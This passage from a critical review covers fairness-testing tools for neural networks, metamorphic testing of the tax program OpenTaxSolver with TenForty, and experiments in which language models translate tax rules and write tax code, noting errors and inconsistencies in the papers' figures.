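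According to the paper, the method was also meant to show developers whether the data or the training was at fault. A fault at the input layer would point to the data, and one further in would point to the training. The method doesn't seem able to do this. As printed, the formula would always pick the first layer, because the divisor there is almost zero, so the program must be treating that layer differently. If the program skips that layer, it can never trace a fault to the data. The inference from layer to cause is also weak, because a network that faithfully learns from biased records could combine sex with other columns in any layer.

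These are the best results from fixing a single neuron in six of the networks:

| Network | Average number of groups | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Students | 6.42 → 2.29 | 100% → 98% |
| COMPAS | 5.19 → 2.66 | 97.6% → 97.1% |
| Bank Marketing | 5.95 → 3.16 | 92.3% → 89.3% |
| German Credit | 5.05 → 3.53 | 100% → 95.6% |
| Census | 22.68 → 18.22 | 88.2% → 85.0% |
| Heart | 6.91 → 6.59 | 96.0% → 91.6% |

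The repair has its largest effect on Students, where it cuts the number of groups by 64.3% and accuracy by two points. The paper describes such figures as reductions in QID, but QID is the logarithm of the number of groups, so the reduction in bits is smaller. Taking logarithms of the averages gives a fall of roughly 55% for Students and only 7% for Census, where the number of groups fell by 20%. The introduction says that the repair brings QID "down to 15%" of its initial value, but no result in the paper's tables comes close, since even the Students network keeps 36% of its groups.

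The accuracies are suspiciously high. A network that classifies every German Credit borrower correctly has probably memorised them. By comparison, the default random forest in the Parfait-ML experiments classified only 74% of validation borrowers correctly. Monjezi and colleagues trained their networks for 1,000 passes through the data and do not say which records they used to measure accuracy. If they used the training records, the true loss of accuracy from switching off a neuron is unknown. Some of the measured discrimination may also come from memorisation, which can make scores change erratically when any column changes.

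### Impossible people and legitimate differences

The main objection to this kind of test is that the copies may describe people who could not exist. DICE changes a person's age without changing their education or marital status, so a married 50-year-old with a doctorate can become a married teenager with a doctorate. The training data contains few such records or none, so the network's scores for them are weak evidence of how it treats real people.

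Monjezi and colleagues accept that this can produce false alarms. They reply that developers can supply rules, such as that nobody below a certain age is married, and that DICE already applies some common-sense limits, such as a range for ages. These measures exclude only the combinations that somebody thinks to forbid. The problem is probably worse for DICE than for tools that change one attribute at a time, because a few unrealistic copies are enough to add groups and raise the min-entropy QID.

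QID measures how much protected information a network uses, but the developer still has to decide which attributes should count as protected and whether using them is wrong. Age, for example, is the only protected attribute in the diabetes data, but it is also a risk factor for diabetes, and a medical model that ignored it would be worse for patients.

### Estimating the worst case

DICE reports the worst cases it has found but cannot estimate how bad the undiscovered ones might be. To estimate these, Trivedi and his collaborators used extreme value theory, a branch of statistics that engineers apply to floods and other rare events. *Fairness Testing through Extreme Value Theory* (Monjezi, Kreinovich and colleagues, 2025) measures how much a person's score rises when only the protected attribute changes. A positive difference means that belonging to their own group lowers the person's score.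 An average difference of 0.05 may look tolerable even though some people lose 0.25. The authors argue that such extremes matter socially, noting that women's participation in the labour market has grown while they remain scarce in highly paid jobs.

The largest values in big samples tend to follow the generalised extreme value distribution, much as averages tend to follow the bell curve. Its three parameters are location (roughly, where the extreme values lie), scale (how spread out they are) and shape. If the shape is negative, the extremes have an upper limit. If it is near zero, they have no limit, but larger values quickly become rarer. If it is clearly positive, very large values remain too likely for a useful guarantee.

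For each group, the method takes the 50 largest differences and fits the distribution to them. If there are too few suitable extremes, a generative model trained on the data set is used to generate data for more people. The measure of unfairness, extreme counterfactual discrimination (ECD), is the location parameter of the disadvantaged group's distribution minus that of the advantaged group's. The fitted distribution also gives a return level, the worst difference to expect in a given number of decisions.

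The authors applied this to a Census network with race as the protected attribute, before and after using exponentiated gradient to make it fairer:

| | Original network | After exponentiated gradient |
|---|---|---|
| AOD | 0.05 | 0.02 |
| Worst difference expected in 2,000 decisions, white people | 0.16 | 0.95 |
| Worst difference expected in 2,000 decisions, black people | 0.47 | 0.81 |
| Size of the ECD | 0.13 | 0.08 |

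The average gap between the groups shrank, but for some individuals the score came to depend almost entirely on race. This is probably because a method can equalise group rates by using race. The example also shows a weakness in ECD. Because ECD compares two groups, it improved even though the worst cases became much worse for both.

The ECD exceeded 0.05 in 19 of 40 combinations of model and task, while the average measure exceeded 0.05 in 10. Four standard methods for reducing bias maintained or improved the AOD in 63% of cases but worsened the ECD in 35%. Trivedi and his co-authors then changed Parfait-ML to search for configurations with a low ECD. This improved the ECD in 18 of 20 cases, compared with 10 for MiniMax-Fairness, a method designed to protect the worst-off group, and 16 for STEALTH, the best of the four standard methods. These results come from separate test data, unlike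 those of the original Parfait-ML experiments.

By the paper's count, the distribution gave usable worst-case estimates in 76 of 80 fits. That count is too high, because two of the 76 have shape values of about −141 and −347, which do not meaningfully describe a tail. The test for whether a sample has enough extremes also looks too easy to pass. It compares the spread of the largest differences with their mean, when it should use the amounts by which those differences exceed the threshold. As printed, any set of values between 0.12 and 0.25 would pass. Monjezi and colleagues note that nobody knows the true worst case, that the method needs models that take the protected attribute as an input, and that its estimates may not hold for people unlike those in the data.

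### A tool inside the code editor

Tizpaz-Niari's group built two later tools without Trivedi. *FairLint-DL* (Rathod and Tizpaz-Niari, 2026) puts DICE's ideas into an extension for the code editor Visual Studio Code. When a developer right-clicks on a data file, the extension trains a small network on it, measures QID, looks for biased neurons and shows which columns influence the predictions most. Training takes about 77 seconds and the analysis about 12. The results apply to this small network, so the developer's own model may behave differently.

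On Census, the tool rated 96% of 500 test records as discriminatory. That figure is unreliable if the program follows the paper's formula, which differs from DICE's. The paper's formula averages the predictions for all of a person's copies and computes the entropy of that average, so a network that gives everyone a 50% chance regardless of sex or race would get the maximum of 1 bit. The tool labels a record discriminatory if the entropy is above 0.1 bits, which happens whenever the average probability is between about 1.3% and 98.7%.

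The German Credit results fit this explanation. The tool flagged all 200 test records as discriminatory, yet the lowest probability among a person's copies was on average 94% of the highest. The network's predictions were uncertain, and its accuracy was 68.5%. It resembles the DICE network that scored 100%, which adds to the doubt about the 100% figure. Subtracting the average entropy of the separate predictions would leave only the part due to protected attributes.

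### Rules for withholding decisions

*Fairness Invariants*, by Akash and colleagues, presents Remi, a tool that describes where a model discriminates. Remi labels each pair of a person and their counterfactual by whether the model treats the two alike, then trains a decision tree to predict the label. In a simple program for predicting reoffending, one rule from the tree (aged 20 or under, with at most three prior offences) covered all 206 people whose result depended on their sex. When a new person matches a rule, the system withholds the automatic decision and refers the case to a human.

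Remi reduced discriminatory decisions by neural networks by 40% to 70%, according to the paper's introduction, or by up to 84%, according to its summary of results. Some entries in the table reach almost 95%. The reduction depends largely on which tool supplied the discriminatory cases. For one Census network, discriminatory decisions fell from 7,173 to 4,111, but the filter also held back 1,323 harmless cases. Remi does not correct the decisions it withholds, so the outcome depends on the people who review them. Its explanations are much harder to read for neural networks than for simple programs. The explanation for a typical Census network has more than 400 rules, each with about 15 conditions.

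### Testing and proof

These tests check only some of the possible inputs, so they cannot show that a network is free of discrimination. Certification tools are designed to prove this for all inputs. *FairQuant* (2024) describes a method that analyses whole regions of inputs at once, using approximations that never miss a possible output and refining them when they are too coarse to give an answer. It calculates the percentages of inputs for which the network is provably fair and provably unfair. These percentages measure how widespread discrimination is among possible records, many of which may match no real person, whereas QID measures how severe it is for one record.

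*Uncovering Discrimination Clusters* (Akash, Kumar and colleagues, 2025), which Trivedi co-authored, presents HyFair, a tool that combines proof with testing. A solver first tries to prove that no two copies of any person get scores further apart than the tolerance. If it succeeds, there can be no discrimination by DICE's measure either. If it finds a counterexample, a random search starts there and looks for the person whose copies fall into the most groups. HyFair uses testing for this second step because proving a limit of k groups means analysing k + 1 copies of the network together, which soon becomes impractical.

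On one Census network with 90 combinations of protected values, HyFair found people whose copies fell into an average of 17.8 groups over repeated runs, compared with 8.7 for Fairify, an earlier solver-based tool. Only about four of HyFair's 2,245 counterexamples reached the maximum of 19 groups, so a tool that stopped at the first counterexample would almost certainly have missed the worst ones.

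## Testing tax software by comparing similar taxpayers

TenForty, named after the American tax form 1040, tests OpenTaxSolver, a free, open-source program that calculates federal and some state income taxes. Its rules are written by hand, not learned from data. Like the fairness work, TenForty compares similar people. It uses machine learning only at the end, when a decision tree summarises the circumstances in which the program fails.

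The comparison also has a different expected result. DICE counts any effect of a protected attribute as discrimination, but tax law often requires such an effect. A blind American gets a larger standard deduction than a sighted one, so a program that gave both the same deduction would be wrong.

### Why tax software is hard to check

American tax statutes run to over 2,600 pages, or nearly 9,000 with Internal Revenue Service (IRS) regulations and rulings. Working out the right answer for even one invented taxpayer takes legal and accounting expertise, and researchers cannot get real returns because of privacy. Tizpaz-Niari, Darian and colleagues (2022) explain in *Metamorphic Testing and Debugging of Tax Preparation Software* that this makes the oracle problem severe.

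Errors in tax software matter because the taxpayer is held responsible for them. The paper cites *Langley v. Commissioner*, a 2013 Tax Court case, for the rule that misusing tax software, even by accident, is no defence against penalties for an inaccurate return. Strictly, the rule covers only misuse by the taxpayer, but the authors take it to cover bugs in the software too. Trivedi makes the same point in *Holding tax software accountable*, a March 2024 University of Colorado Boulder article. More than 72 million Americans prepared their 2020 returns without a professional, and people on low incomes are more likely to rely on free, unregulated programs.

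Nina Olson, then the National Taxpayer Advocate, had earlier tested several tax programs for the 2005 tax year on four invented taxpayers. Several showed no questions about tax relief for victims of Hurricane Katrina. TenForty is meant to automate this kind of check.

### Metamorphic relations

A metamorphic relation is a rule about how a program's outputs on related inputs must compare. The standard example is the sine function. A tester may not know the sine of 1.3, but sin(x) = sin(x + 2π) for every x, so a program that gives different answers for 1.3 and 1.3 + 2π has a bug. Passing this test doesn't prove that the program is correct, because a program that always returned zero would also pass.

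Tax rules work in the same way. In 2020, married people who filed separately could not claim the earned income tax credit, which supports workers on low and moderate incomes and goes on line 27 of the form. If two separate filers have identical records except that one claims the credit and the other does not, their refunds must therefore be equal. In logic:

for all x, y: (x.status = separate) ∧ (x ≡₂₇ y) ∧ (x.line27 > 0) ∧ (y.line27 = 0) ⟹ F(x) = F(y)

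Here x ≡₂₇ y means records x and y match everywhere except on line 27, and F is the refund, with tax owed counting as a negative refund.

Some rules need four taxpayers. Couples filing jointly could claim the full education credit on incomes up to $160,000, with less available between $160,000 and $180,000. Comparing a couple on $150,000 with a couple on $170,000 would not test this, because their refunds also differ for other reasons, such as the ordinary tax on the extra $20,000. The relation therefore uses two versions of each couple, one claiming a larger credit than the other:

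F(x) − F(y) ≥ F(x′) − F(y′)

The couple on the left has the lower income, and x and x′ are the versions with the larger claim. Each subtraction isolates the effect of the larger claim. If claiming $1,000 more adds $1,000 to the lower-income couple's refund, it must add no more than $1,000 to the other couple's.

This relation is weak, however, because a program that did not apply the income rule would add $1,000 in both cases and pass. That probably explains why OpenTaxSolver passed all 18,060 tests of this relation for 2020 but failed almost every test of the $180,000 cut-off.

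### The argument from precedent

American courts follow *stare decisis*, the doctrine that similar cases should receive similar rulings. Tizpaz-Niari, Trivedi and their co-authors argue that the correctness of tax software must therefore also be judged by comparing similar taxpayers. They link this to the tax concepts of horizontal equity, which requires similar treatment for people in similar situations, and vertical equity, which concerns how treatment should vary with income.

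All 16 relations used to compare taxpayers come from IRS forms and publications, which Trivedi and his co-authors worked through with legal and tax experts. The income limits in the relations come from those publications, not from court rulings, and the researchers had to update them for each tax year.

Similarity alone would also mislead a tester, because tax law has strict cutoffs. According to the IRS's *Earned Income Credit (EIC)* (2021), the official guide for 2020 returns, a worker with $3,650 of investment income could still claim the credit, but anyone with more could not. Two nearly identical people can therefore be owed quite different refunds. Metamorphic testing needs a rule that connects the two cases, and it would work equally well in a country where courts don't follow precedent.

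### How TenForty searches

For each relation, TenForty repeats these steps for 15 minutes:

1. Take a stored taxpayer and change the record at random, within the relation's conditions, to get a base case.
2. Alter the fields that the relation allows to differ, to get a follow-up case.
3. Run OpenTaxSolver on both and measure how far the refunds depart from the relation.
4. If the departure is greater than 1.0 (presumably one dollar), label the pair "failed". If it is the largest departure so far, start the next round from this taxpayer.
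5. Otherwise, label the pair "passed" and return to step 2 with the same base case. After 90 passes in a row, return to step 1.

The printed algorithm contains a slip: it never updates the largest departure, so every failure would become the new starting point.

The number 90 comes from a statistical test. Suppose the authors want to know whether at least 95% of the follow-ups to a base case would pass. If the true share is below 95%, the chance of K passes in a row is less than 0.95ᴷ. If every follow-up passes, the chance is 1. A run of K passes therefore favours the perfect program by a factor of more than 1/0.95ᴷ. The authors require a Bayes factor, the ratio of these two chances, of 100:

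1/0.95ᴷ ≥ 100

K ≥ ln 100 ÷ (−ln 0.95) = 4.605 ÷ 0.0513 ≈ 89.8

The paper describes a version that initially treats all pass rates as equally likely. It gives nearly the same answer. After 89 passes, the odds that the pass rate is at least 95% exceed 100 to 1.

This assurance is limited to random alterations of one taxpayer, and a 95% pass rate still allows rare bugs. One education credit rule failed in only 33 of 18,096 tests, far less than 5%. TenForty found those failures because it went on to test other taxpayers.

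### Turning pairs into explanations

A decision tree expects each row of data to have its own label, but a single tax return neither passes nor fails a metamorphic relation. Only the pair does. TenForty therefore puts both returns in one row, with two copies of each column. For a separate filer with an income of $30,000, an invented pair would look like this:

| Income_1 | Income_2 | Line 27_1 | Line 27_2 | Label |
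|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30,000 | 30,000 | 500 | 0 | Failed |

An ordinary tree-learning algorithm can then look for conditions that distinguish failed pairs from passed ones. For separate filers claiming the earned income credit, the tree showed that OpenTaxSolver failed unless income was below $16,720 and the refund was below about $80.

A tree that splits on one column at a time can only approximate some tax rules. For example, people who itemise their deductions may deduct only the medical expenses above 7.5% of their income, but the tree for that rule split at a fixed $13,487 of expenses. In *Metamorphic Debugging for Accountable Software*, Tizpaz-Niari, Darian and Trivedi (2024) suggest trees that can combine several columns in one split.

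TenForty also builds trees from the program's internal behaviour, such as how often a loop runs. For separate filers, the tree pointed to a loop at line 93 and a condition at line 2,156. As in the earlier work, the tree shows only a correlation. If the programmer left out an eligibility check, there is also no faulty line to find.

### What TenForty found

Tizpaz-Niari and colleagues tested the OpenTaxSolver versions for tax years 2018 to 2021, repeating each experiment ten times. They found no failures for 2018 or 2019. Seven relations failed for 2020 and six for 2021 (the counts are averages per run):

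| Rule | Failures, 2020 | Failures, 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| Earned income credit, separate filers | 16,381 of 19,936 | 0 of 32,343 |
| Earned income credit, joint filers above the income limit | 18,258 of 18,258 | 16,556 of 16,556 |
| No education credit for separate filers | 15,744 of 19,596 | 15,886 of 16,989 |
| No education credit for joint filers from $180,000 | 18,166 of 18,193 | 16,494 of 16,528 |
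| A larger education credit claim never lowers the refund (joint filers up to $160,000) | 33 of 18,096 | 33 of 16,492 |
| No deduction for medical expenses up to 7.5% of income | 15 of 36,160 | 5,508 of 27,348 |
| Itemising never hurts joint filers when it exceeds the standard deduction | 10 of 36,235 | 8 of 32,363 |

The paper is inconsistent about 2021. Its overview says that the rule for separate filers failed and the income limit passed, but its results table shows the reverse. The table is almost certainly right, because it matches the later discussion and is the only version that fits the paper's explanation, which is that separate filers became eligible for the credit in 2021, so behaviour that had been wrong became correct without any change to the program.

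The authors identify three kinds of failure. The most common is a missing eligibility condition, as with separate filers and the income limits. Another appeared after the 2020 version began letting users choose whether to itemise. Some users who itemised could deduct medical expenses that were too small to qualify.

The remaining failures occurred when refunds were close to zero. The authors attribute them to the limited precision of computer arithmetic, but such errors are normally a tiny fraction of a cent, well within the tolerance of 1.0. Another possible cause is that the tool or the program handled the switch between a refund and tax owed inconsistently, since the paper defines F in one place as never negative and in another as negative when the taxpayer owes money.

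The university's article also says bugs appeared especially when a taxpayer was disabled. The published results do not support this, because both relations on age and disability passed every test in all four years.

### Are the relations themselves right?

The tests of the earned income credit change line 27 and keep the rest of the record the same. This implies that the user enters the credit and OpenTaxSolver does not calculate it. If so, the program's arithmetic may be correct, and it fails by accepting a claim it should reject. This finding is still useful because a warning could protect someone who misunderstood the rules. But it counts as a bug only if the program is supposed to check eligibility as well as add up the form.

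At least one relation misstates the law. It requires that a person aged 65 or over never get a smaller refund than an otherwise identical younger person, because the standard deduction rises at 65. But according to the IRS guide for 2020, a worker without children had to be at least 25 and under 65 to claim the earned income credit. (On a joint return, only one spouse had to be in that range.) A single worker with $10,000 in wages owed no income tax before or after turning 65, so they gained nothing from the larger deduction but could lose the credit. The IRS's *Topic no. 601, Earned Income Credit* still lists the same age range.

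A program that applied the age rule correctly would therefore fail this relation. OpenTaxSolver passed all 36,255 tests of the relation for 2020, probably because it accepted whatever credit the record contained.

Another relation is correct but misses most of the errors it might catch. It checks that joint filers with incomes above $56,844, the limit for couples with three or more children, do not receive the credit. The limit for couples without children was $21,710, so a program that wrongly gave the credit to a childless couple with an income of $40,000 would pass.

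The clean results for 2018 and 2019 may also be less reassuring than they look. When the authors adapted the relations to earlier forms, they changed the line number for deductions but listed no change for the credit line numbers. If those had moved too, the tests may have altered the wrong field, and a relation that requires equal refunds would pass easily. The paper does not explain how the tool handled this.

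### Benefits software and code as law

*Metamorphic Debugging for Accountable Software* extends the argument to software that tells poor households which benefits they can claim. Its main example is a study by Nel Escher and Nikola Banovic (2020) of "Do I Qualify?", a screening website in Pennsylvania. Escher and Banovic wrote their own version from the official handbooks, generated households from census data and compared its answers with the website's. The website rejected every test household for subsidised child care, although at least 4.6% were potentially eligible.

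Tizpaz-Niari and colleagues present this as a form of metamorphic testing, but it lacks the method's main advantage of not needing an oracle, because someone had to write a second program to act as one. Ordinary comparisons between households might have missed the error, because a website that rejects everyone never treats a poorer family worse than a richer one. To catch it, a tester would need a rule that some change to a household must turn a rejection into an acceptance.

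Trivedi says in the university's article that software, if proven correct, "could stand in for the text that the government releases". He believes people could examine code for discrimination more easily than legal prose. TenForty is far from providing such a proof, because it samples taxpayers and checks 16 rules. Someone would also have to decide what the text means before judging whether the code matches it. The IRS invited the team to present its work at a research conference in June 2024.

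### Language models that write rules and tax code

Writing relations by hand takes time, and the law changes every year. In *On the Potential and Limitations of Few-Shot In-Context Learning* (2023), Srinivas, Das, Trivedi and colleagues tested whether language models could translate 33 tax rules from English into logic. Two co-authors graded the translations from 1 to 5, where 5 meant a match with the expert version and 3 meant one mistake.

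GPT-3.5 did best when it first listed the conditions and then wrote the formula in response to a separate prompt. With two worked examples, its formulas averaged 3.16, but those for rules with six or more conditions averaged only 2.13. Alpaca, a much smaller model, averaged 1.71. The models often left out the requirement that two taxpayers match in every other respect, or copied a "greater than or equal" sign from an example when the rule needed the opposite. The experiment did not test extracting the rules from IRS documents, which the experts had already done.

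The team then asked models to update the tax code itself. Gogani-Khiabani, Dewangan and colleagues (2025), in *Technical Challenges in Maintaining Tax Prep Software with Large Language Models*, gave GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 the rules for 2021, with or without a working program for 2020. Each model wrote ten versions, which the researchers ranked by their resemblance to reference code and by how often their answers agreed with the majority. The top-ranked versions got this many of 100 test returns exactly right:

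| Task | GPT-3.5, no old code | GPT-3.5, old code | GPT-4, no old code | GPT-4, old code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tax brackets | 0 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Brackets and deductions | 1 | 21 | 45 | 51 |
| Brackets, deductions and earned income credit | 2 | 56 | 43 | 48 |

Agreement between versions was a poor substitute for an oracle. When GPT-3.5 was not given the old code, its top version for brackets and deductions agreed with the majority every time but was correct only once. The experiments ran from autumn 2023 to spring 2024, and the authors report that even small models have since become good at updating Python tax code.

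Gogani-Khiabani, Saha and colleagues combined code writing with metamorphic testing in *An LLM Agentic Approach for Legal-Critical Software* (2025), a paper for the ICSE 2026 conference. In their system, Synedrion, one language model turns IRS text into structured rules, others write and review the code, and another looks for violations and sends them back for repair.

Synedrion uses what the authors call higher-order relations, which compare rates of change. Checking that tax rises with income would not catch a program that wrongly taxed all income at 12%. Synedrion can try three taxable incomes around the 2021 boundary between the 12% and 22% brackets, such as $35,000, $40,525 and $48,000. From the first to the second, tax should rise by 12% of the extra income. From the first to the third, it should rise by about 17.8% of the extra income, because part of the increase falls in the higher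 bracket. The faulty program gives 12% both times, so it fails the test. One formula in the paper would not catch this error, although the authors say it does. It requires two rates to differ by less than 0.12, and a flat tax passes because its rates are equal.

The hardest of the six tasks was calculating tax on pension payments. The table gives the average share of tests passed over ten attempts, with the worst attempt in brackets:

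| Method | GPT-4o-mini | GPT-4o | Claude 3.5 Sonnet |
|---|---|---|---|
| One direct prompt | 2% (0%) | 18% (5%) | 29% (14%) |
| Synedrion without metamorphic tests | 62% (45%) | 83% (72%) | 85% (78%) |
| With pairwise relations | 68% (55%) | 86% (83%) | 90% (86%) |
| With higher-order relations | 75% (69%) | 93% (88%) | 95% (93%) |

Most of the improvement came from dividing up the work, especially from having a model set out the tax rules first. Metamorphic testing helped most with the worst attempts, but it raised the amount of text processed on this task from about 111,000 tokens (word fragments) to 450,000. The comparison did not include a single model with the same budget to revise its own code, so some of Synedrion's advantage may come from having more attempts. Newer models would probably score higher with any of these methods.

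Gogani-Khiabani and colleagues still needed an oracle to score the programs, so they wrote a reference program for 2021 by hand and spot-checked parts of it against other software, including OpenTaxSolver. They acknowledge that their reference program may contain bugs.
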